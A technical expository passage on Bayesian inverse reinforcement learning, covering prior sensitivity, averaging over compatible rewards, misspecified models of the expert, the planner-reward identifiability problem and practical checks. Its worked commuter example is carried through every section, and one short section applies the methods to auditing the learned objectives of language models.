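| Number of weights | Error with the true Gaussian prior | All zeros, if 0.1 is the variance | All zeros, if 0.1 is the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 0.83 | 1.90 | 0.60 |
| 64 | 0.76 | 2.53 | 0.80 |
| 144 | 1.22 | 3.79 | 1.20 |
| 256 | 1.53 | 5.06 | 1.60 |
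| 576 | 2.33 | 7.59 | 2.40 |
| 1,024 | 3.13 | 10.12 | 3.20 |

With 64 or more weights, the reported errors (here for maximum entropy) are within about 5 percent of the last column. If 0.1 were the variance, 500 actions would have removed 90 percent of the squared error in 1,024 weights, which is hard to believe. So 0.1 was probably the standard deviation, and the large fall in weight error mostly reflects a prior that pulls the weights towards zero, because the true weights were already close to zero.

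The MAP rewards still contained information from the demonstrations. They led to policies almost as good as the expert's, while an all-zero reward gives an agent no reason to prefer any policy. That information was in small differences between weights, which barely affect the total error.

### Averaging over every compatible reward

An analyst with no basis for a prior might hope to avoid choosing one by treating all compatible rewards alike. Lazzati and Metelli, in their 2025 paper on reward centroids, sort existing methods by how they handle these rewards. Some methods pick any compatible reward, which may not be the true one. Others plan for the worst case or average over all the compatible rewards.

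Preparing for the worst requires limits on the rewards. If the commuter's $b$ could be any number, travelling and staying home could each be arbitrarily bad, so neither would be safer. Lazzati and Metelli construct an example in which unbounded rewards give every policy an infinite worst-case loss. The analyst's choice of limits affects the answer much as a prior does.

Averaging needs bounds too, but it gives a remarkably simple result. For a causal-entropy expert who visits every state, the average compatible reward under Lazzati and Metelli's prior is, after rescaling,

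$$r(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s).$$

This is Cao and colleagues' formula with all the free values $v(s)$ set to zero. Their prior limits those values to a range centred on zero, so they cancel in the average. For an expert who follows the action-level Boltzmann model, the average is $\log \pi(a \mid s)$ minus its maximum over the actions in that state, so the expert's most likely action in each state gets a reward of zero.

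For the commuter, the causal-entropy version gives the bridge a reward of $\ln 0.8 = -0.22$ and each ring-road route $\ln 0.1 = -2.30$. The difference is 2.08, as it must be, but the probability of travelling instead of staying home is now only 0.09, lower than in any row of the earlier table. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so no recorded option can have a higher reward than an outside option worth 0. Lazzati and Metelli do not propose using the average in this way, since they keep the same states and actions in the new environment. But they note that Fu, Luo and Levine discussed the same logarithmic reward in 2017 and showed that it can lead to errors in new environments, which is a reason for caution even in their setting.

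Lazzati and Metelli's prior favours no policy in the environment where the expert acted, but they prove in an appendix that it can favour some policies in other environments. In their example, an agent in the first of two states has two actions, and both keep it there. Under the prior, each action is equally likely to be the better one. In the new environment, the second action moves the agent permanently to the second state, which has its own reward. An agent that hardly discounts the future should then take the first action if its reward is higher than the second state's.

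Suppose the average reward per step lies between −1 and 1 in both states, and the worse action is at most 2 below the better one. The prior probability that staying is optimal is then one third instead of one half. Half the time, the first action was the worse of the pair in the old environment, so the prior tends to give it a low reward, but it does not lower the second state's reward in this way.

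In particular environments, the ordinary uniform prior makes some policies of an optimal expert more likely than others. If the transition probabilities are themselves uniformly random, however, all deterministic policies are equally likely on average. Whether a prior is neutral therefore depends on the choice of environments, and an analyst who plans to use a reward in a particular new environment should check what the prior predicts there.

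### A procedure for checking sensitivity

The analyst can first refit the model under several reasonable priors, keeping the likelihood and $\beta$ fixed because changing $\beta$ rescales the rewards, which could be mistaken for sensitivity to the prior. Changing the variance of $a$ relative to that of $b$, or moving a prior mean, reveals the prior's influence. Varying only the overall width can hide it. Doubling both variances, for example, leaves the commuter's estimates at 1.04 and −1.04 under unlimited data, which would wrongly suggest that the prior hardly matters. For MAP estimates, the influence formula from the start of this section gives a quick first answer without refitting.

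Weights and policies need separate comparisons. Before comparing weights, it helps to remove differences that cannot affect any decision of interest, such as a constant added to every option's reward. To compare policies, the analyst can plan with each fitted reward and calculate how much value the plan loses under each of the others. If the weights differ but the losses are small, the prior affects the explanation of the behaviour more than how well the resulting plans perform, at least in that environment.

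The next step is to make the same comparison in the environments where the reward will be used. Where the predictions diverge, a few new observations can be more informative than any number of old ones. Suppose the commuter chooses between the north route and staying home on 20 mornings, and travels on 5. Before these mornings, the predicted probability of travelling was 0.26 under the earlier prior with variances of 1 and 1, and 0.40 under the one with variances of 4 and 1. Afterwards, the probabilities are 0.25 and 0.28.

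To test how well the whole method recovers a known reward, the analyst chooses a reward, simulates as many demonstrations as the real data contain, and runs the same fitting program on them. Some of the chosen rewards should have low probability under the prior. For example, a commuter with $a = 4$ and $b = 1.92$ enjoys driving and would travel on 87 percent of mornings. With equal prior variances, even unlimited trips lead the method to estimate 1.04 and −1.04 and predict 26 percent. If the analyst drew all the test rewards from the prior, such cases would be too rare to affect the average error. The report should also give the error from guessing the prior mean as a baseline, for the reason the gridworld table illustrates. The same kind of test works for the intention prior, and the sweep over $\alpha$ with a known number of intentions was one example.

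Finally, the analyst can detect a prior that overrides the data by simulating new behaviour from the posterior and comparing it with the recorded behaviour. Suppose the commuter takes the bridge on 80 of 100 trips and the analyst uses a zero-centred Gaussian prior with a standard deviation of 0.3 on $\theta$. The MAP estimate is then 1.33, which implies a bridge share of 65 percent, and only about 1 percent of simulated sets of 100 trips contain 80 or more crossings. This check cannot detect a bad split between $a$ and $b$, because every split with the same difference predicts the same trips.

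### Auditing language models

Researchers have begun to apply Bayesian IRL to language models, treating the model as the expert and its responses as behaviour. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) aims to infer which objectives a model has learned in training. It criticises earlier IRL work, including another 2025 Bayesian method for language models, for stopping once it has estimated the reward.

The proposed audit first infers a posterior over rewards. It then adds evidence step by step and tracks how much the posterior contracts, to measure the remaining uncertainty. Finally, it uses the inferred reward for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of fine-tuning a language model with a learned reward, and checks whether the resulting policy is useful.

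Contraction is worth measuring, but a single overall figure can mislead. After 1,000 trips, the commuter's posterior for $a-b$ is about 18 times narrower than the prior, so the total area the posterior covers has shrunk by the same factor, but the uncertainty about $a+b$ has not changed. An auditor should therefore report contraction separately for different combinations of weights, especially those that matter for prompts unlike the ones in the audit.

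Fine-tuning is a valuable check on whether the inferred reward can guide behaviour, but it cannot resolve one ambiguity. If a prompt is a state and a whole response is an action, adding a different constant to the rewards for each prompt does not change which responses the model prefers. Ortega (2026), in *Notes on the Reward Representation of Posterior Updates*, derives the same limit for a general class of decisions in which an agent starts from a baseline distribution and is penalised for departing from it. When the new behaviour is exactly a Bayesian update of the baseline, it determines the relative incentives within each context, but fixing the absolute rewards requires an outside convention.

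RLHF commonly uses a penalty of this form, so both versions of the reward would give fine-tuning the same target policy. An auditor could then say with some confidence that the model prefers one answer to another for a given prompt. If the auditor compared rewards across prompts, for instance to find the requests the model is most reluctant to fulfil, the result would still depend on the prior or on restrictions built into the reward function.

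## Recognising that the model of the expert is wrong

Refitting under several priors cannot show whether the likelihood is right, because every refit uses the same likelihood. If the expert does not act as the likelihood describes, the model of the expert is misspecified, and more demonstrations narrow the posterior without making it more accurate. The posterior concentrates on the reward whose predictions come closest to the observed behaviour, and that reward can be far from the expert's actual reward.

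### A commuter who discounts more steeply than the model assumes

Suppose the ring road has a view worth 1, which the commuter enjoys immediately. The bridge gets the commuter to work in time for a quiet half hour, which is worth $\theta = 2$ but comes five steps later. The commuter follows the Boltzmann model with $\beta = 1$ and a discount factor of 0.8, so at the moment of choice the half hour counts for only $0.8^5 \times 2 \approx 0.66$. The log odds of the bridge are $0.66 - 1 = -0.34$, and the commuter crosses it on 41 percent of mornings.

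An analyst knows what the view is worth but assumes a discount factor of 0.95. Solving $0.95^5\,\theta - 1 = -0.34$ gives $\theta = 0.85$. The analyst concludes that the commuter prefers the view to the half hour, but the commuter actually values the half hour twice as much as the view. The table uses a flat prior and the usual large-sample approximation, and holds the bridge's share fixed.

| Trips | Estimate of $\theta$ | 95% interval | Probability that the half hour is worth more than the view |
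|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.85 | −0.78 to 2.47 | 0.43 |
| 100 | 0.85 | 0.33 to 1.36 | 0.28 |
| 1,000 | 0.85 | 0.68 to 1.01 | 0.03 |
| 10,000 | 0.85 | 0.80 to 0.90 | Under one in a million |

The interval contains the true value of 2 after ten trips but excludes it after a hundred. Simulating trips from the posterior would not reveal the error either, because the fitted model reproduces the bridge's share of trips exactly.

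### Which departures leave the reward usable

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors of this kind a model is robust to. They treat a model of the expert as a function from rewards to policies. The expert has reward $R^*$ and follows the policy $g(R^*)$, where $g$ is the true model. The analyst has unlimited data and so knows this policy exactly, but assumes a model $f$ and finds a reward $R_h$ with $f(R_h) = g(R^*)$.

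Skalse and Abate call $f$ robust to $g$ if every such $R_h$ is equivalent to $R^*$. They also require that $f$ would recover an equivalent reward if it were the correct model, and that $f$ can produce every policy that $g$ can. Without that last condition, an algorithm could be given behaviour that is impossible under its own model.

Two rewards can be equivalent in a weaker or a stronger sense. They are weakly equivalent if they have the same optimal policies, and strongly equivalent if they rank all policies in the same order. Strong equivalence holds exactly when the rewards differ only by positive scaling, potential shaping and S′-redistribution, which changes the rewards for the possible outcomes of an action but keeps their average. For example, a reward of 1 for taking the lane with the level crossing is equivalent to a reward of 2 if the barrier is up and 0 if it is down, when each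 is equally likely.

| Analyst's model | Inferred reward has the right optimal policies if the expert… | Inferred reward ranks all policies correctly if the expert… |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | (tolerates no departure) | (tolerates no departure) |
| Boltzmann | takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | follows the Boltzmann model with a different $\beta$ |
| Causal entropy | (no simple description) | follows the causal-entropy model with a different weight on entropy |

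All of this assumes that the analyst has the right discount factor and transition probabilities.

The Boltzmann model does well by the weaker standard, since the expert's care can vary from junction to junction. But that standard may not be enough. On the way home, the commuter chooses between three routes at once. Suppose their rewards are 2 for the bridge, 1 for the north route and 0 for the south route, but out of habit the commuter takes them on 60, 10 and 30 percent of evenings. The Boltzmann model correctly ranks the bridge first but wrongly ranks the south route above the north one, so a car that plans with the inferred reward will take the south route when the bridge is closed.

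An analyst who uses a probabilistic model can still choose the wrong one. In the original three-route example, a causal-entropy commuter with $\theta = 0.5$ takes the bridge on only 45 percent of mornings, because the fork makes the ring road more attractive. An analyst using the Boltzmann model would infer $\theta = -0.19$ and wrongly conclude that the commuter dislikes the bridge.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers experts who are slightly mistaken about the objective. If a single reward close to the true one explains the expert's behaviour in every environment under consideration, the learned reward transfers about as well as the expert does, apart from the usual estimation error. This condition is demanding, and the commuter who discounts steeply fails it because the best-fitting reward changes with the delay.

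### Small errors in the discount factor or the dynamics

Even the weaker guarantee fails if the model of the expert assumes the wrong discount factor or transition probabilities. The theorem applies to a wrong discount factor for any model whose policies do not change under potential shaping, in any environment where the choice of action sometimes affects what happens next. It applies to wrong transition probabilities for any model whose policies do not change under S′-redistribution. The optimality, Boltzmann and causal-entropy models meet both conditions on policies.

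In 2022, Skalse and Abate thought that a nearly correct discount factor would presumably still give a reward with similar optimal policies. Two years later they tested this idea and found no such guarantee. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure how far apart two rewards are. They first remove any difference due to shaping or redistribution and scale both rewards to length 1, then take half the straight-line distance between them. Rewards that rank policies identically are at distance 0, and rewards that rank them in opposite orders are at distance 1. However small the error in the discount factor or the transitions, no bound below 0.5 holds for every reward. (The paper describes 0.5 as nearly orthogonal. By its own formula, perpendicular rewards are 0.71 apart and 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees,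 which is still a large error.)

Their explanation for the discount factor uses an agent that can go straight from $s_0$ to $s_2$ or make a detour through $s_1$. Adding $\gamma_1 x$ to the reward for the first leg of the detour and subtracting $x$ from the reward for the second changes the detour's value by $\gamma_1 x - \gamma_1 x = 0$ for an expert with discount factor $\gamma_1$, so the expert's behaviour stays the same. If the analyst assumes a discount factor of $\gamma_2$, the value changes by $(\gamma_1 - \gamma_2)x$. With $\gamma_1 = 0.90$, $\gamma_2 = 0.91$ and $x = 1{,}000$, it falls by 10. The old and new rewards therefore produce the same behaviour in the expert but can favour different routes under the analyst's discount factor, so the reward the analyst infers from that behaviour cannot be close to both.

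For the dynamics, they describe a grid on which the expert's moves are noisy. When the expert tries to go right, it moves right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, but the analyst believes that every move goes in the intended direction. One reward might give 1 for each of these three outcomes, while another gives −1 for moving right and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1, so the expert behaves the same under either. Under the analyst's dynamics, however, the first reward favours going right and the second penalises it.

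This example works only if rewards can depend on the state a move leads to. Restricting rewards to the form $r(s,a)$ rules out the example but does not solve the problem, because the effect of potential shaping on such rewards also depends on the transition probabilities.

The theorems describe the worst case over all reward functions, and it can be extreme. With discount factors of 0.90 and 0.91, reversing a preference worth a few units takes offsetting rewards in the hundreds. In the commuter example, where $\theta$ is the only unknown, a small error in the discount factor does little harm. If the true value is 0.95 and the analyst uses 0.96, the estimate of $\theta$ is 1.90 instead of 2.

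Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the rewards can help. If a set of likely rewards contains the true one with probability $1-\delta$, and the algorithm chooses from that set, any guarantee that holds on the set holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. A reward prior that makes huge offsetting rewards improbable is therefore a defence, as long as it does not exclude the true reward.

The 2024 paper also proves that if the possible rewards include all those of some fixed size, no continuous model of the expert guarantees any useful accuracy under small errors in the observed policy. The Boltzmann and causal-entropy models are both continuous. For example, in the Boltzmann model a commuter with $\theta = 0.01$ takes the bridge on 50.25 percent of mornings, and one with $\theta = -0.01$ takes it on 49.75 percent. Their preferences are opposite, so the distance is 1, yet their behaviour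 is nearly identical. This is less worrying than it sounds, because the distance ignores the size of rewards, and confusing these two commuters reduces the reward by only 0.01 per trip.

Experiments are more encouraging than the theorems about partial improvements. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) cite *Human irrationality* (2021) as finding that a wrong model of human behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that a more accurate model reduces them.

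### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

An analyst who distrusts every fixed model of the expert might try to infer the model together with the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone cannot determine both the model and the reward. They use the word "planner" for whatever turns a reward into behaviour, including all of a person's skill and biases. A planner $p$ and a reward $R$ explain a policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$.

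Consider a commuter who takes the bridge every day:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Chooses the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the bridge, 0 for the ring road |
| Chooses the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the bridge, 0 for the ring road |
| Takes the bridge whatever the reward is | 0 for everything |

Each row predicts every trip perfectly. The planner in the last row would predict them just as well with any other reward, so every reward function is compatible with the record. Observing the commuter in new environments narrows the ambiguity that remains under a correct model, but it cannot tell these three explanations apart, because one can build the same three for whatever the commuter does there.

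Armstrong and Mindermann use a 2017 result by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever policy an agent follows to help the commuter, some compatible reward makes its loss at least half of the largest possible loss.

The natural response is to favour simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest program that outputs both. A short instruction can apply the planner to the reward to give the policy, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. But short instructions also turn the policy into each of the pairs in the table, for example by assigning a reward of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else. These degenerate pairs are therefore about as simple as any compatible pair can be. Similarly, a short instruction turns any pair into its opposite, with the reward negated and a planner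 that undoes the negation.

The proof assumes a programming language in which these basic operations take at most some small number of bits, $c$, to encode. It also assumes that the analyst knows the policy and the environment exactly.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the split people would consider reasonable is much more complex than the degenerate ones. It has to include details such as the size of each bias and why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Judgements about what counts as a mistake also vary between cultures, and even within one person. If the reasonable split takes 1,000 more bits to describe than a degenerate one, a prior that halves the probability for each extra bit makes it $2^{1000}$ times less probable.

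The conjecture is plausible but unproven, and the main conclusion does not depend on it. If it is false, the reasonable pair may be as short as the degenerate ones, but simplicity is still not a reliable reason to choose it.

A better objection is that explanations that are "about as simple" can differ greatly in probability. A gap of only 10 bits means prior odds of about 1,000 to 1. In many languages, a planner that seeks the highest reward might well be a few symbols shorter than one that seeks the lowest and then reverses the sign. However, a language whose built-in search finds the smallest value would favour the opposite pair. The commuter's behaviour gives no reason to prefer either language, so choosing one amounts to making an assumption about the commuter.

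### Assumptions and evidence that can select a planner

Ordinary IRL avoids this problem by fixing the planner in advance, which risks choosing the wrong one. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that something like this is necessary. They use the term "normative assumptions" for beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so they must share some of these assumptions.

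Assuming that the expert is nearly optimal rules out the planner that seeks the lowest reward and the one that ignores rewards, but it still allows a reward of 1 for exactly what the person does. The person's behaviour is perfectly optimal for that reward, so every slip would count as something the person wanted. The analyst therefore also has to restrict the reward, for instance to a weighted sum of a few features that cannot single out each action. With both assumptions, the analyst can infer the weights well when mistakes are random, but repeated mistakes in the same direction still distort them.

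An analyst could also learn the planner from tasks where the rewards are known. For example, they could offer the commuter payments at different delays, find a discount factor of 0.8, and use it to infer $\theta = 2$ from the bridge trips. This assumes that the commuter discounts money and quiet half hours in the same way.

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, tests a general version of the idea by learning the demonstrator's whole planning algorithm, in a form that gradient methods can adjust, instead of assuming a particular bias. This could infer rewards more accurately than assuming the wrong bias. But replacing an exact planner with an adjustable approximation reduced accuracy by more than learning the biases improved it. Shah and colleagues recommended a compromise between learning the planner flexibly and assuming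 known human biases. Better approximate planners could make flexible learning more useful, since the loss came from the approximation.

If the bias is known, a biased person's behaviour can even be more informative than a rational person's. *Human irrationality* gives the example of a person near a hole, with two possible rewards in different directions. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so their behaviour doesn't show which one is. An optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward.

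The analyst can also use evidence other than demonstrations. If the commuter were asked to choose between the view and the half hour, with both available immediately, the answer would contradict the estimate of 0.85. Skalse and Abate suggest combining IRL with other data, and cite a 2018 study that trained agents to play Atari games using both demonstrations and people's preferences. But answers are also behaviour, so interpreting them requires a separate planner. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's statements about their values can change with the order of the questions. Still, an answer about immediate rewards does not depend on the discount factor, so it can correct an error that the trips share.

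### Signs of a wrong model, and remedies

A wrong model often gives different estimates in different tasks. Suppose the commuter's true discount factor is still 0.8 and the analyst still assumes 0.95, but the half hour sometimes comes sooner or later than five steps after the choice.

| Delay in steps | Bridge share | $\theta$ fitted at this delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 1.68 |
| 5 | 41% | 0.85 |
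| 10 | 31% | 0.36 |

The commuter's preference is the same in every row, so the steady fall suggests that the discounting is wrong. If the analyst instead fits a single $\theta$ to equal numbers of trips at delays of 1 and 10, the estimate is 1.31. The model then predicts bridge shares of 56 and 45 percent, too low at the short delay and too high at the long one. With 100 trips at each delay, the standard error at the long delay is about 5 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain the 13-point gap there. The predicted overall bridge share would be almost right, so the analyst has to compare predictions with behaviour separately for each condition.

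A mixture model might hide the same error by adding a second intention. One group of trips would seem to come from a commuter who values the half hour highly, and another group from a commuter who hardly cares about it. Before interpreting these groups as different goals, the analyst should check whether they coincide with a condition such as the delay, and whether the extra group disappears under a better model of the expert.

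The remedy here is to estimate the discount factor too. The shares at delays of 1 and 5 determine both unknowns, giving $\gamma = 0.8$ and $\theta = 2$. But they cannot show whether the commuter discounts exponentially. As Skalse and Abate note, much behavioural research suggests that people discount hyperbolically, so that a reward $n$ steps away counts for $1/(1+kn)$ of its value. A hyperbolic model with $k = 0.56$ and $\theta = 2.50$ also fits both shares. At a delay of 10 steps, it predicts a bridge share of 35 percent, while the exponential model predicts 31 percent. Separating the two models reliably would take roughly 700 trips at that delay. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) covers experts who do not discount exponentially.

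Errors can also vary over time. If the commuter's two ring-road trips were the first two of the ten, they may have been experiments by someone still learning the roads. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier methods for suboptimal humans assume a fixed policy, and instead infers rewards from people who are still learning, without requiring them to be noisily optimal or to learn greedily. A simple check is to fit early and late trips separately.

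Isolated anomalies need a different treatment. Suppose the bridge's advantage over the ring road is $\theta$ on 99 ordinary mornings, and the commuter takes the bridge on 95 of them. The Boltzmann estimate of $\theta$ is $\ln(95/4) = 3.17$. On the hundredth morning, a crash makes the bridge's advantage ten times as large, but the commuter takes the ring road. Including this trip lowers the estimate to 1.80. If the model allows 1 percent of choices to be random, the estimate is 3.29, because the model can attribute the trip to chance.

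Zheng and colleagues give each action its own reliability in their model for the same purpose. They attribute outliers in taxi data to new drivers, who may misjudge the costs of roads, and dishonest ones, who may take detours to raise the fare. Outlier models work when most of the behaviour fits the model of the expert. They cannot correct for steep discounting, because it affects every trip and so no single trip stands out.

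The commuter may also have taken the ring road because they didn't know about the crash. In that case the choice was sensible given what they believed, and the analyst should model that belief. Rawat and Rust count both beliefs and preferences among the things to infer from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work in which Evans and colleagues infer preferences together with biases such as short-sighted planning.

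The difficulty is that a belief and a preference can have the same effect. Suppose the commuter takes the lane with the level crossing on 65 percent of mornings. Let $q$ be the probability that the commuter gives to an open barrier, and $w$ any extra liking for the lane. In the Boltzmann model with $\beta = 1$, the log odds of taking the lane are

$$2q - 1 + w = 0.6.$$

An optimist with $q = 0.8$ and $w = 0$ fits the observed choices, and so does a well-informed driver who likes the lane, with $q = 0.5$ and $w = 0.6$. Observing more mornings of the same kind would not distinguish them. But on days when an open barrier is worth 4 instead of 2, the optimist takes the lane 90 percent of the time and the well-informed driver 83 percent. The analyst could also ask the commuter how often the barrier is open.
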